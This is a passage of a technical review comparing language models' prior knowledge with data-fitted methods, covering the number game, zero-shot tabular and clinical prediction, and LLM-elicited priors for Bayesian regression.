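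The program doesn't use the measured outcomes when it picks neighbours, though. Only the language model is given them, and it had shown no sign of learning from them. The hybrid may therefore do better mainly because it applies the model's prior knowledge to more candidates. Some versions also use embeddings made for genes or molecules, which add information that the model alone didn't have.

Another way to divide the work gives the data more influence over the result. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes families of equations, and a numerical program estimates their parameters and decides which family the data support best. Predictions improved when the program, rather than the language model, estimated the parameters, and improved again when the program also chose the family. The second change raised the share of cases in which the top choice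 was the true family from 79.3% to 84.8%.

### The number game

A language model could fail to learn from gene experiments for many reasons, including the number of genes. The *number game*, which psychologists have used since the 1990s to study how people learn concepts, removes most of these reasons. A computer program produces a few whole numbers between 1 and 100 according to a hidden rule, and the player judges whether it would also produce some other number. People and language models already know the likely rules, such as even numbers or multiples of 5, so the difficulty is in choosing among them given one to four examples.

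Suppose the program produces 2, 16 and 4. These are all even, but they are also all powers of 2. If the program draws at random from the numbers that fit its rule, the probability of getting n particular examples is

p(examples | rule) = 1 / (size of the rule)ⁿ

where the size is how many numbers the rule allows. Smaller rules that still fit therefore gain on larger ones with every example, which is known as the *size principle*. There are 7 powers of 2 up to 100 and 50 even numbers. Take a player who considers only these two rules and finds them equally likely at first. After the single example 2, the odds are 50 to 7 in favour of powers of 2, and the probability that 12 fits the rule is 12%. After all three examples, the odds are (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1, and the probability for 12 is 0.3%. Nothing has contradicted "even numbers", but it would be a remarkable coincidence if a program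 drawing from all of them had produced only powers of 2. A player who merely checks whether each rule fits would stay at 50% however many powers of 2 appeared.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with people on 146 sets of examples. One set was 93, 43, 83 and 53. Of the numbers up to 100, ten end in 3 and fifty are odd, so the size principle favours "numbers ending in 3" over "odd numbers" by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. People's answers clearly followed the narrower rule, but GPT-4o's did not. Across all the sets, none of the models showed strong evidence of favouring narrower rules in this way when the prompt contained only the examples and the question.

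Padmanabhan and colleagues then added a list of each number's properties to the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. GPT-4o's answers now matched people's almost perfectly. Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain the earlier failure, because the models' knowledge of such facts was unrelated to how they played. GPT-4o apparently could choose between rules but did not come up with the right ones without the list. However, the list helps a lot, because it names the rules that the test is about.

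### Too little from one example

OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering, made a different mistake. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) asked it about every number from 1 to 100 after each of 255 sets of examples. Given only the number 15, some people accept nearby numbers and some accept multiples of 5, but o1-mini rarely accepted any number other than 15.

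Bazigaran and Sohn compared these answers with several versions of a Bayesian player. The full version starts with prior probabilities for many rules, including ranges such as 20 to 30, and averages the predictions of all rules that fit. Its predictions were fairly close to people's answers. The version closest to o1-mini had no prior and used only the rule that made the examples most probable. After a single example, that rule is always "15 and nothing else", because a rule that allows only one number gives that number a probability of 1. After 15 and 70, the narrowest range that fits contains 56 numbers, while "multiples of 5" contains 20 and so makes the examples more probable. More examples removed most of o1-mini's overfitting. With four, its answers were about as close to the full Bayesian player's as people's were.

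The comparison gives less support to the size principle as an account of people. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 is the largest possible difference, people were 0.36 from the full Bayesian player and 0.33 from a version that ignored the size of the rules. Averaging over several rules mattered far more, since a player that used only its most probable rule was 0.60 from people.

Some newer models still settle on one rule too soon. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of tests that compares models with people, includes a game with the examples 15, 39 and 35. Only two of eleven people thought 41 was likely to come next. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all said it was likely in each of ten runs, because all the numbers are odd. But the three examples are also all in the teens or thirties, and there are only 20 such numbers, so the size principle favours that rule over "odd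 numbers" by about 16 to 1. A player would be undecided only if they found "odd numbers" about sixteen times as plausible before seeing the examples. The researchers picked this game because models and people disagreed so strongly, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is.

Newer models do much better when they are given the possible hypotheses. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds of fictional proteins with random probabilities, so that nothing from pretraining could help. The models had to infer a protein's class from a series of measurements. Without step-by-step reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten measurements. When no exact formula existed, they could write and run code to approximate the probabilities closely. A current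 model with such tools might therefore learn from the gene experiments where Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not. It would still have to decide which properties of the genes to consider, which the protein test does not require.

### Testing where a hypothesis comes from

Removing, shuffling and flipping labels are three versions of the same test, which anyone with a hypothesis fitted to data can run. The table shows the results to expect in a balanced task if the hypothesis is right 70% of the time with the true labels.

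| Change to the examples | Accuracy if the rule comes only from the labels | Accuracy if it comes only from prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them | no rule to apply | 70% |
| Shuffle the labels | about 50% | 70% |
| Flip the labels | 30% | 70% |

Of the three methods, shuffling the labels best isolates what a model learns from them. Removing the examples also removes the texts, from which a model can learn, for instance, that all the hotels are in Chicago. Flipping the labels preserves the pattern, so a capable model may notice that they are backwards and correct them. Shuffling leaves only chance patterns. Hiding the feature names does the opposite of shuffling, because it prevents the model from using its prior knowledge but leaves the labels intact.

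One shuffled run isn't enough, because a model can write different hypotheses each time even from the same examples. A researcher can instead run the whole procedure once with the true labels and 19 times with different shuffles, and score every result on the same correctly labelled held-out cases. If the labels made no difference, the true run would score highest only one time in twenty. In the shuffled runs, every step before this final scoring that uses labels has to use the shuffled ones. If a researcher shuffles the examples in the prompt but still picks the best hypothesis by its score on true labels, as refinement did, the true labels can still influence the result.

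Comparing the predictions case by case is also useful, because accuracy can stay nearly level while many individual answers change, as happened with the hotel reviews. If shuffling the labels changes nothing, a regression on the same examples can help explain why. If the regression does better with true labels than with shuffled ones, the examples contain a pattern that the language model missed. If it doesn't, there may be too few examples for either method to learn from.

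## Model knowledge against fitted rules on small tables

A language model can use a table's column names to apply its prior knowledge. For example, it can link "glucose" to diabetes before it sees any patient's data, whereas a regression has only the numbers in the column. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) measured the value of this prior knowledge by asking how many labelled rows a conventional method needs to predict as well as a language model that has none.

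The TabLens benchmark has 99 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes. Its core is 24 public tables on subjects such as diabetes, credit risk and votes in the US Congress. Eight newer tables date from after October 2024, so only one of the models tested could have seen them in pretraining. The other 67 data sets are artificial or contain free text. The models were GPT-4o-mini, three sizes of the open model Qwen3, and GLM-4.7-Flash, all small or old by now.

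The main conventional method is TabPFN-3 Plus, a neural network trained on many kinds of artificial tables. It takes the labelled rows and the new ones as input and predicts the missing labels, without fitting any weights to the task. It therefore has prior knowledge about patterns common in tables, but none about medicine or finance.

### How many rows the knowledge replaces

The table gives the average AUC on the 24 core tables. The language models read the labelled rows as examples in the prompt.

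| Method | 0 rows | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | .635 | .669 | .666 | .684 | .696 | .708 |
| Qwen3-14B | .733 | .754 | .774 | .784 | .792 | .801 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .725 | .763 | .774 | .779 | .786 | .792 |
| TabPFN-3 Plus | – | .696 | .721 | .772 | .814 | .845 |

When all methods get the same rows, Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o-mini are ahead with 4 and 8 rows, about level with TabPFN with 16, and behind with 32. Their scores start high because of prior knowledge, but 64 examples add only about .07, while TabPFN gains .15 between 4 and 64 rows.

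Grushina and colleagues conclude that zero-shot judgment is as good as a model fitted to up to about 16 labelled rows. In this table, the two better models' zero-shot judgment matches TabPFN with only eight or nine rows, since TabPFN scores .721 with eight rows and .772 with 16. But elsewhere the paper reports averages on the same 24 tables of .736 for TabPFN with 16 rows and .731 for zero-shot GPT-4o-mini, which would support the claim of 16.

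The scoring also favours methods that guess. If a model's AUC was below .5, meaning it ranked the cases backwards, Grushina and colleagues replaced it with one minus the AUC. They argue that a backwards ranking is as useful as a correct one because anyone can reverse it. But a user needs enough labels to notice the reversal, and a zero-shot user has none. The rule also undermines their test of whether the models beat chance, since no score can fall below .5.

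Results varied widely between subjects. With no examples, GPT-4o-mini told giant stars from dwarf stars almost perfectly, with an AUC of .995, but scored .522 at predicting which callers to a health hotline were satisfied. Both tables are among the eight newer ones, where its average was .664, compared with .731 on the core tables. TabPFN's average also fell, by .04 or .08 depending on which baseline is right, so the newer tables are probably harder. If the fall was only .04, some contamination in the core tables could explain the rest of GPT-4o-mini's drop. The researchers also had models fill in missing cells of tables the models recognised, and found signs of memorisation in two of the 24.

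Newer models show a similar pattern. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning switched off, and several other recent models on ten tables. With about 64 or more labelled rows, a newer version of TabPFN and methods trained on the same rows matched or beat every language model that read the rows in its prompt. With very few rows, a strong language model was still a reasonable choice.

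Language models compare better with fitted models when the data is free text. TabLens tested both on eight tables that mix text with other kinds of columns. Using only the text columns, GPT-4o-mini scored .687 with no examples, while TabPFN scored .539 with 16 examples. With all the columns, TabPFN was ahead, .719 to .677.

### The complexity threshold

Grushina and colleagues limit their claim to simple data, which they identify by *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent quantities needed to describe a row. A table with height in centimetres, height in inches and weight has three columns but an intrinsic dimension of about two. The researchers averaged several standard estimates of this dimension, which can be computed without labels or a language model.

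The search for the threshold used 35 tables of random numbers, which small random neural networks had labelled 0 or 1. The simplest network is a weighted sum of five columns, and the most complex uses nine layers and 50 columns. These are some of the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Columns | Intrinsic dimension | AUC, no examples | AUC, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | .602 | .748 |
| 10 | 9.0 | .561 | .579 |
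| 20 | 15.7 | .578 | .587 |
| 50 | 32.0 | .516 | .523 |

They conclude from the decline in the third column that zero-shot judgment is most promising below a dimension of about nine and that users should collect data above that. But the prompts for these tables contained no column names or description. Without examples, a model could not know whether high values meant 0 or 1, so its true average should be .5 at every level of complexity.

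The excess over .5 most likely comes from reversing low scores. If a model guesses that larger numbers mean 1, the guess will agree or disagree with the hidden rule by chance, and either raises the score. These chance correlations are also stronger with fewer columns. Ignoring the sign, two random weightings of five independent columns correlate at .38 on average, and two weightings of fifty columns at .11. The scoring rule alone would therefore make zero-shot scores fall as columns are added.

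The last column of the table shows that sixteen examples helped a great deal when the rule was a weighted sum of five columns, but hardly at all when the rule was more complex. So the experiment shows a limit on what these models learn from examples, and it doesn't test their knowledge of the world. On real tables, complexity may even favour prior knowledge, because fitting needs more examples to beat guessing when there are more weights to estimate.

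### Rules that produced the labels

TabLens also tests whether written rules can replace data. For this test, a language model invented a counterpart to each core table by designing the columns, writing a program to fill them with random values, and writing three rules for the label. A row counts as positive if at least one rule applies. In the diabetes example, the rules are glucose above 120 with a body mass index above 30, age over 50 with a family history, and insulin above 150 with low physical activity.

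The researchers then gave models different combinations of the rules, a description of the task and 16 labelled examples. The last column leaves out GLM, which they ran on only part of the benchmark.

| In the prompt | Qwen3-14B | GPT-4o-mini | Range over four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | .645 | .653 | .573–.653 |
| Description | .665 | .734 | .581–.734 |
| 16 examples | .695 | .718 | .620–.718 |
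| 16 examples and description | .762 | .795 | .644–.795 |
| Rules and description | .862 | .779 | .732–.862 |
| All three | .843 | .818 | .714–.843 |

TabPFN scored about .72 with 16 rows. Rules with a description beat it for all four models, though only narrowly for the smallest, while rules alone did worse than 16 examples. Rules alone may have done worse because the benchmark's prompts without a description also leave out what the columns mean, and a model can't apply a rule about glucose if it can't identify which number is glucose.

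These results are weak evidence about rules that someone has to discover. According to the prompts, the rules had produced the labels, so a short program applying them would have scored 1.0. The rules also came from language models, usually in the same family as the one being tested, so they agreed with the model's prior knowledge. A real expert's rules may be wrong, and the most valuable ones may contradict common belief.

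In Grushina and colleagues' tests, adding the rules to 16 examples and a description still raised the scores of all four models, by .02 to .08. These figures don't support their further conclusion that rules stop helping after about 16 examples. Once a model had the rules and the description, the examples added little, and they lowered the scores of two models.

Even with correct rules, the best score was only .862, so models often misapplied them. The prompts required a single 0 or 1 as the answer, so the models could not write out their checks of three conditions. A program is a better choice for applying rules of this kind.

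### Rules from a few rows

FeatLLM, a method that Han, Yoon and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning*, uses a program in this way. A language model first describes, from general knowledge, how each column should relate to the outcome. It then reads a few labelled rows and writes ten conditions for each class, such as "glucose above 140" for diabetes. The model turns the conditions into code, which gives each row a 1 for every condition it meets and a 0 for every other. The score of a class is

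w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀, with every w ≥ 0

where the z's are these ones and zeros. The labelled rows determine the weights but can't make one negative, so they can silence a condition but not reverse it. FeatLLM repeats the whole process 20 times and averages the resulting probabilities.

Using GPT-3.5 on 13 tables, Han and colleagues measured how much average AUC depends on the fitted weights and on the first step, in which the model uses general knowledge.

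| Labelled rows | Full method | Loss with equal weights | Loss without the general-knowledge step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .757 | .014 | .050 |
| 16 | .784 | .026 | .015 |
| 32 | .803 | .058 | .024 |
| 64 | .814 | .049 | .017 |

With four rows, counting the conditions is almost as good as weighting them, and the difference may be due to chance. With 32 rows, fitting the weights is clearly better. Dawes's comparisons of equal and fitted weights showed the same pattern. Averaging over several sets of rules mattered even more than fitting the weights. Using one set instead of 20 lowered the score by .05 to .07 at every sample size, so a single set of written rules is a much weaker method than FeatLLM.

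In 2024, FeatLLM averaged .807 on eleven tables with 16 rows, against .727 for direct judgment by the same model, GPT-3.5, with the rows in its prompt, and .763 for logistic regression. TabLens repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini. On its core tables, direct judgment scored higher than FeatLLM with 16 rows, .774 to .749. Its lead was .02 to .03 at most sample sizes and nearly disappeared at 64 rows. On the eight newer tables, FeatLLM was slightly ahead with no labelled rows (.674 to .664) and behind with 4 to 64.

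The two comparisons use different tables, so they don't prove that a better model caused the reversal. But HypoGeniC's advantage over direct judgment also shrank when researchers tested it with newer models and a stronger baseline. When accuracy is about equal, written rules may still be worth using because they can be faster. On one table, FeatLLM took 14 minutes to set up and then classified each row in far less than a millisecond, while direct judgment took about half a second per row.

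### Trees from column names alone

A language model can also write a rule for a table without seeing any rows. In *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree*, Knauer, Brisson and colleagues (2025) had four models write decision trees from only the column names and the outcome to predict. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of questions, such as whether pain is above 5 and then whether the patient is over 60. These trees are hypotheses based only on the models' prior knowledge, with at most two questions before each prediction.

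Knauer and colleagues compared decision trees that language models wrote from prior knowledge with trees fitted to data, using 15 small tables. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that a method finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. The models' trees typically scored .15 to .22 lower than the fitted trees, but they scored higher on 27% of the tables. The choice of public tables favoured fitting, because the researchers kept only those on which a shallow fitted tree could do well.

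Two tables were private medical data that no model could have seen in pretraining. GPT-4o's tree scored .66 on the table about recovery from a knee ligament injury, where the fitted tree scored .49. Trees from three of the four models scored .61 or .62 on the table about pain after an injury, where the fitted tree scored .45. These results are encouraging for rare conditions, but two small tables can't show how often to expect them.

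A tree written from column names can also do far worse than guessing. On votes in the US Congress, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tree scored .11, most likely because it had swapped the two parties. A few labelled rows would have exposed the mistake. TabLens also tested such trees, written by GPT-4o-mini, and they scored .594 on the core tables. The same model scored .728 when it judged the rows directly, so writing its knowledge down lowered its score even more than it lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's on the hotel reviews.

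### Ten patients

Medicine is a realistic setting for using prior knowledge, since a hospital may have only a few dozen patients with a rare disease. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients, then had them predict the outcomes of 400 others. The models predicted death from sepsis within 30 days, the spread of stomach cancer to the lymph nodes, and which of two subtypes of acute leukaemia a patient had. All three data sets appeared after the models' training cutoffs.

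With 10 patients, both models had a higher AUC on all three tasks than every conventional method, including logistic regression, tree-based methods and TabPFN. With 20, they were clearly ahead on sepsis and stomach cancer. They did about as well with 10 patients as the conventional methods did with 50. Their AUC also varied 2 to 15 times less between sets of training patients, as one would expect if most of the prediction came from prior knowledge.

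The small samples explain much of this. Ten typical sepsis patients include one or two deaths, too few for any method to learn which of the 20 measurements matter. The conventional methods also got no medical knowledge, not even whether a higher value of each measurement should raise or lower the predicted risk. A better test for a language model would be to compare it with a score that weights the measurements equally, with signs chosen by a doctor. Dawes's results suggest such a score could do well with so few patients. Since every prompt contained at least ten patients, we can't tell from the study whether the examples helped at all.

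To find the source of the advantage, Bigan and Dufour removed the context by replacing measurement names with codes, putting all values on a common scale, and calling the outcomes 0 and 1. Both models then did no better than the conventional methods. Removing only the units made no difference. Moving each name to the next measurement lowered accuracy on sepsis and leukaemia but hardly at all on stomach cancer, where values such as "T2", a tumour stage, can be understood without a column name. These results are strong evidence that the advantage came from medical knowledge. Both researchers own shares in a company that develops predictive models.

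Fitting again does better than prior knowledge when there are many patients to learn from. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compares GPT-5.3 Instant with XGBoost, a method that fits many small decision trees, at predicting which patients with a brain haemorrhage would die in hospital. XGBoost learned from 1,016 patients and reached an AUC of .913 on 435 others. The language model reached .874 with no examples. The difference is statistically clear, but modest given that only XGBoost learned from patient outcomes. The study used only one training size, so it doesn't show how few patients XGBoost would need to match the language model.

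Adding examples lowered the language model's score slightly, to .861, but all of the examples were patients who had died, which made the model even more likely to predict death.

### Good rankings, bad probabilities

A doctor often needs a probability as well as a ranking. With a cut-off of 50% estimated risk of death, GPT-5.3 Instant with no examples correctly predicts about 83 of the 86 deaths in the haemorrhage study, but it also predicts death for about 154 of the 349 survivors. To balance the two kinds of error, the cut-off must rise to 86% for GPT-5.3 Instant and fall to 16% for XGBoost. With other prompts, the best cut-off for the language model ranged from 74% to 88%, so a cut-off chosen for one prompt may not suit another.

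A few labelled cases may be enough to fix this kind of error. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found that a language model's probabilities on a task are often all too high or all too low, even when the model ranks the cases well. Correcting a constant shift requires estimating one number, while a regression on the sepsis data has to estimate more than twenty. Bigan and Dufour corrected their models' probabilities using only the training patients, and the errors fell to about the level of the best conventional methods. However, one of the three corrections they tried made the predictions less useful in practice on two of the tasks, so the choice of correction matters when there are few cases.

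### Success on one column and failure on the next

Someone who can't check a model on the outcome of interest might check it on something similar. Ren and colleagues tested this idea on 316 zero-shot tasks from 31 data sets. They had models predict the usual outcome for each table, and also predict other columns from the remaining ones. A user with census records, for example, might check whether a model can predict income before trusting it to predict commuting time.

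For all four models in the study, the average score on a data set's other columns was a poor guide to the score on the intended outcome, so checking it was nearly useless. For GPT-4o-mini, 81% of the variation in AUC was between columns of the same data set and only 19% was between data sets. This also counts against intrinsic dimension as a guide, because tasks from the same table share almost all their columns and so have almost the same dimension.

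Part of the variation is because some columns are hard for any method to predict. When Ren and colleagues divided the model's AUC by that of an XGBoost model trained on labels, the share of the variation that was between data sets rose to 53%, so language models do perform better in some subjects than in others. But a user without labels can't make this adjustment and needs to know the absolute accuracy of the predictions.

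The spread of a model's predictions was a better guide. If a model gives nearly every borrower a 30% risk of default, it probably can't tell which ones are more likely to default. GPT-4o-mini's AUC averaged .72 over all tasks, but .84 on tasks where its predicted probabilities had a standard deviation of at least .4, meaning most were close to 0 or 1. There were clear exceptions, so a wide spread is a reason to test a model further, but it can't replace labels.

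Rewriting the table is another check that needs no labels. Zhang and colleagues presented the same rows as lists, sentences or differently ordered columns. For every model, including GPT-6 Luna, about a third or more of the decisions changed under at least one rewrite, although overall accuracy often changed little. Some of the models were *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each possible answer instead of text. Their least confident decisions were the most likely to change, so a user can tell which rows to check by hand. But 17% to 23% of these models' decisions on table rows were wrong and stayed the same under every rewrite, and a user needs labelled rows to find these errors.

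## A model's guesses as the starting point for regression

A language model's knowledge of what the columns mean can be more useful than a fitted model when there are only a handful of labelled rows, but the fitted model is usually better once there are a few dozen. A regression can combine the two by starting from the language model's guesses about the coefficients and moving away from them as labelled cases accumulate. How well this works depends on how good the guesses are and on whether the language model or the data determines how much to trust them.

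### From a prompt to a coefficient

The prompt describes the task and the features but contains no data. In their version, Zou and Liu told the language model to act as an expert statistician and stated that the outcome and all features have a standard deviation of about 1. For each coefficient, the model returns a mean (its best guess), a standard deviation (its uncertainty) and a one-sentence reason. The two numbers define a bell-shaped prior distribution for that coefficient.

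With one feature, the regression simply shrinks its estimate towards the guess, and the stated standard deviation determines how strongly. Suppose the model's guess for the effect of floor area on house prices is 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2, while 20 sales give an estimate of 0.1. With a noise variance of 1, the result is 0.27. If 200 sales gave the same estimate, it would be 0.13. When features correlate with one another, the regression has to combine all guesses and data at once:

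coefficients = (S⁻¹ + XᵀX/s²)⁻¹ (S⁻¹m + Xᵀy/s²)

Here m is the list of guesses, S contains their squared standard deviations, X is the table of features, y is the list of outcomes, and s² is the noise variance. XᵀX grows with every case while S⁻¹ stays fixed, so with enough cases the data outweigh the guesses.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, turned this idea into a method. A language model rephrased both parts of the prompt ten times, which gave 100 combinations. For each combination, the model guessed a mean and a standard deviation for every coefficient, and the prior was a mixture of the 100 resulting bell curves. They compared it with a standard prior, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, on one synthetic and five clinical data sets. At every sample size, the prior from at least one of three language models gave the best predictions.

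The most convincing case involved predicting urinary tract infections from home sensors in 78 people with dementia. Their records were private, so no model could have seen them in pretraining. All three models' priors beat the standard prior at every sample size, and the regression reached its peak accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with the standard prior.

The synthetic test is much weaker evidence, because the prompt contained the equation that generated the data. It shows only that a model can turn a description into a prior. *LLM-Prior* (2025) has a similar demonstration. Its description of the Old Faithful geyser included waits of about 55 and 80 minutes, and the model returned a prior with peaks at exactly 55 and 80.

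Capstick and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the same knowledge when it judges cases directly. They had GPT-3.5 predict outcomes for made-up cases and fitted a weighted sum to its predictions. The coefficients in this sum were often close to zero and differed from those GPT-3.5 gave when asked for them. After seeing labelled examples, it updated its predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires on only one of five data sets. Asking this old model for coefficients therefore brought out knowledge that it didn't use when judging cases directly.

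### An audit with stronger baselines

The standard prior in *AutoElicit* is a weak baseline because its standard deviation of 1 allows for coefficients much larger than most true ones, so it hardly shrinks the estimates toward zero. A fairer baseline is also centered on zero but uses the data to set how strongly to shrink. Zou and Liu compared priors from Claude Opus 4.7 and a smaller Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with several baselines of this kind.

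They used six data sets with six to ten features each. Two cover California house prices, one with real outcomes and one with simulated ones. Three others cover diabetes progression, breast tumour diagnosis and New York City house sales. The sixth is a stress test in which a random number generator chose the true coefficients. For each main comparison they drew 100 random splits, with 20, 35, 50 or 100 training cases, and gave every method the same splits. The table shows root mean squared error on new cases after training on 20 cases. The guesses came from Gemini for the New York data and from Claude for the rest.

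| Data | Standard prior | Best prior centred on zero | Model's guesses | Change against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York sales | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California, simulated outcomes | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California, real outcomes | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The diabetes row shows how much the baseline matters. Claude's guesses cut the error by 13% relative to the standard prior, but nearly all of that gain comes from stronger shrinkage, which doesn't require a language model.

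New York is the clearest success, although the advantage fell to 2.2% with 50 sales and disappeared by 100. With 20 sales, the model's guesses reduced the regression's error to 1.011, but the outcome has a standard deviation of about 1, so predicting the average price for every house would do roughly as well.

On the real California data, the best prior centred on zero has a lower squared error than Claude's guesses over all test cases, but a few extreme cases produce most of that error. Among test cases within the range of the training data, the guesses do better, with an error of 0.686 against 0.705. A user who cares about typical houses would therefore prefer the guesses, while one who needs to avoid very large errors would prefer the prior centred on zero.

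The comparison also somewhat favors the baselines, because it uses the best one in each row, whereas an analyst would have to pick one without seeing the test errors. If the baseline were always the method that estimates a common amount of shrinkage for all coefficients, Claude's guesses would be about 5% better on the simulated California data and 4% worse on the real data.

The two language models can also have opposite effects. On breast tumours, Claude's guesses lowered a standard measure of error in the predicted probabilities by 11.5%, while Gemini's raised it by 16%.

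Zou and Liu then wrote down a selection rule and used it to collect 18 more problems from public archives, with Gemini as the only source of guesses. With 20 cases, the guesses beat the best prior centred on zero on six problems, by 1.7% to 7.4%, and were 9% to 57% worse on four. The difference was small on the other eight. Two of the four failures used artificial data whose descriptions didn't match how the data were generated.

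One of the six successes, on buildings' energy efficiency, looks fragile. The rule selected this dataset twice, from two archives, and Zou and Liu counted only the first copy, where the guesses cut the error by 7.4%. On the second copy, newly elicited guesses raised the error by 0.3%. The data on concrete strength also appeared twice, and the guesses cut the error on both copies, by 4.7% and 3.7%.

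### Hidden names, wrong labels and new sales

To find out where the gains come from, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with "feature_1", "feature_2" and so on. Claude then returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient, which is exactly the standard prior, and Gemini returned means at or near zero. The useful information in the guesses therefore depends on the names.

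When a prompt prohibited this default, Gemini's guesses had the right sign 52% of the time, which is about chance. The guesses mostly followed the same pattern for every data set, with the first and third coefficients positive and the second and fourth negative.

A second control kept the New York sales but gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. In all 20 shuffles, Gemini's guesses followed the descriptions. In an earlier trial, such guesses gave an error 10% higher than the standard prior did, so a mislabelled spreadsheet can make a good prior harmful. When the columns kept their real names and only the descriptions were wrong, the guesses barely changed on 17 of 28 problems, because Gemini relied mainly on the names.

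Neither control can distinguish understanding from memory, since a model's training data may include a tutorial that lists the coefficients for a well-known data set. This is less likely for the New York data. The 1,434 sales were recorded between 20 May and 30 June 2026, long after Gemini's training cutoff, so Gemini can't have memorised the rows. It could still have learned that larger houses cost more, which is the kind of knowledge a prior should contain.

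Three artificial problems tested whether a model can derive coefficients it has never seen. One was to predict the pressure drop in a pipe from quantities such as its diameter. Known physics implies the coefficients, but the prompt left out the formula. Gemini gave the right sign for every relevant feature's coefficient and exactly zero for every irrelevant feature, but it got the sizes wrong. With 20 cases, its guesses beat the best baseline by 5% and 7% on two problems and tied with it on the third.

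Zou and Liu's comparison of alternative guesses suggests that rough sizes matter, although they conclude that the model contributes reasoning about signs and zeros rather than sizes. They kept the signs but set every guess to 0.3 or −0.3, which amounts to equal weighting as the prior. On the New York data, this gave about a third of the gain from the full guesses. On the other three data sets in the table, it did worse than starting from zero, perhaps because 0.3 is too large for many coefficients.

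### Twenty answers with the same mistake

*AutoElicit* relies on many rephrasings of the prompt, and averaging the answers should help if their errors differ. Zou and Liu listed each answer's error on every coefficient and found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between these lists. The correlations were about as high between rephrasings as between repeated answers to one prompt, and Claude's errors closely matched Gemini's.

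At a correlation of 0.95, the formula for averaging judgments implies that averaging 20 answers cuts the error variance of a single answer by only 5%. In practice, averaging didn't reduce the error. The distance between Gemini's guesses and the true coefficients went from 1.15 with one answer to 1.16 with 20 on the simulated California data, and stayed at 0.72 on the diabetes data.

Much of the shared error arises because the models mostly gave the effect of each feature on its own, while a regression coefficient describes a feature's effect with the other features held fixed. Suppose floor area and number of rooms correlate at 0.8, and only floor area affects the price, with a coefficient of 0.5. The number of rooms on its own still predicts the price with a slope of 0.4, because houses with more rooms tend to be larger. A model that returns 0.5 and 0.4 is right about each feature separately,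 but for a house one standard deviation above average on both, adding the two effects predicts 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Better instructions hardly reduced this error, even when the prompt listed the correlations and asked for effects with the other features held fixed. Algebra can convert the separate effects into the right coefficients, but it magnifies small mistakes in those effects. If the model in the example gives 0.3 for rooms instead of 0.4, the conversion returns 0.72 for floor area and −0.28 for rooms. On all four data sets in the table, the converted guesses gave worse predictions than the original ones.

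The cause varies. On the stress test, the errors stayed almost perfectly correlated after Zou and Liu removed the part due to separate effects. Models also share errors on other kinds of tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' mistakes were more similar when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which concerns rough numerical estimates, cites a study in which taking the median of 30 answers helped weak models a great deal but didn't help the strongest.

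Treating such answers as independent evidence does more harm than averaging them, which only wastes computation. If 20 independent sources each give a coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.2, they justify a combined standard deviation of 0.2/√20, or 0.045. Logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the bell curves together, makes this calculation. If all 20 answers are off by the same 0.3, the pooled prior has the same error but a much smaller standard deviation. With a noise variance of 1, a prior from a single answer would do at least as well as a plain estimate up to 100 cases, but the pooled prior would do so only up to about 11.

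The same thing happened with Gemini's real answers. On the diabetes data, intervals that should contain 90% of the true coefficients contained 76% when based on one answer and 10% when based on 20 pooled answers. On the simulated California data, the share fell from 42% to zero. It is safer to average the answers' means and set the prior's variance to their average stated variance plus the variance between them, so that repeated answers alone don't make the prior narrower.

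### Estimating the prior's strength from the data

Even in a single answer, the standard deviation a model gives is unreliable. In Zou and Liu's tests, ranges that should have contained 95% of the true coefficients contained from 10% to 100% of them, depending on the model and data set. They also cite *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), where such ranges from eleven models contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (2025) found that models' more confident priors were often worse than their vaguer ones.

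Alternatively, the analyst can keep the means, discard the stated standard deviations and estimate one common standard deviation, t, from the labelled cases. The analyst first subtracts the prediction implied by the guesses from every outcome. The remainder is only noise if the guesses are good, but still depends on the features if they are bad. The analyst then chooses the t that makes this remainder most probable.

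In practice, a computer finds t by repeating a short calculation. It fits the regression with a provisional t and then sets

t² = (sum of squared differences between fitted coefficients and guesses) / γ

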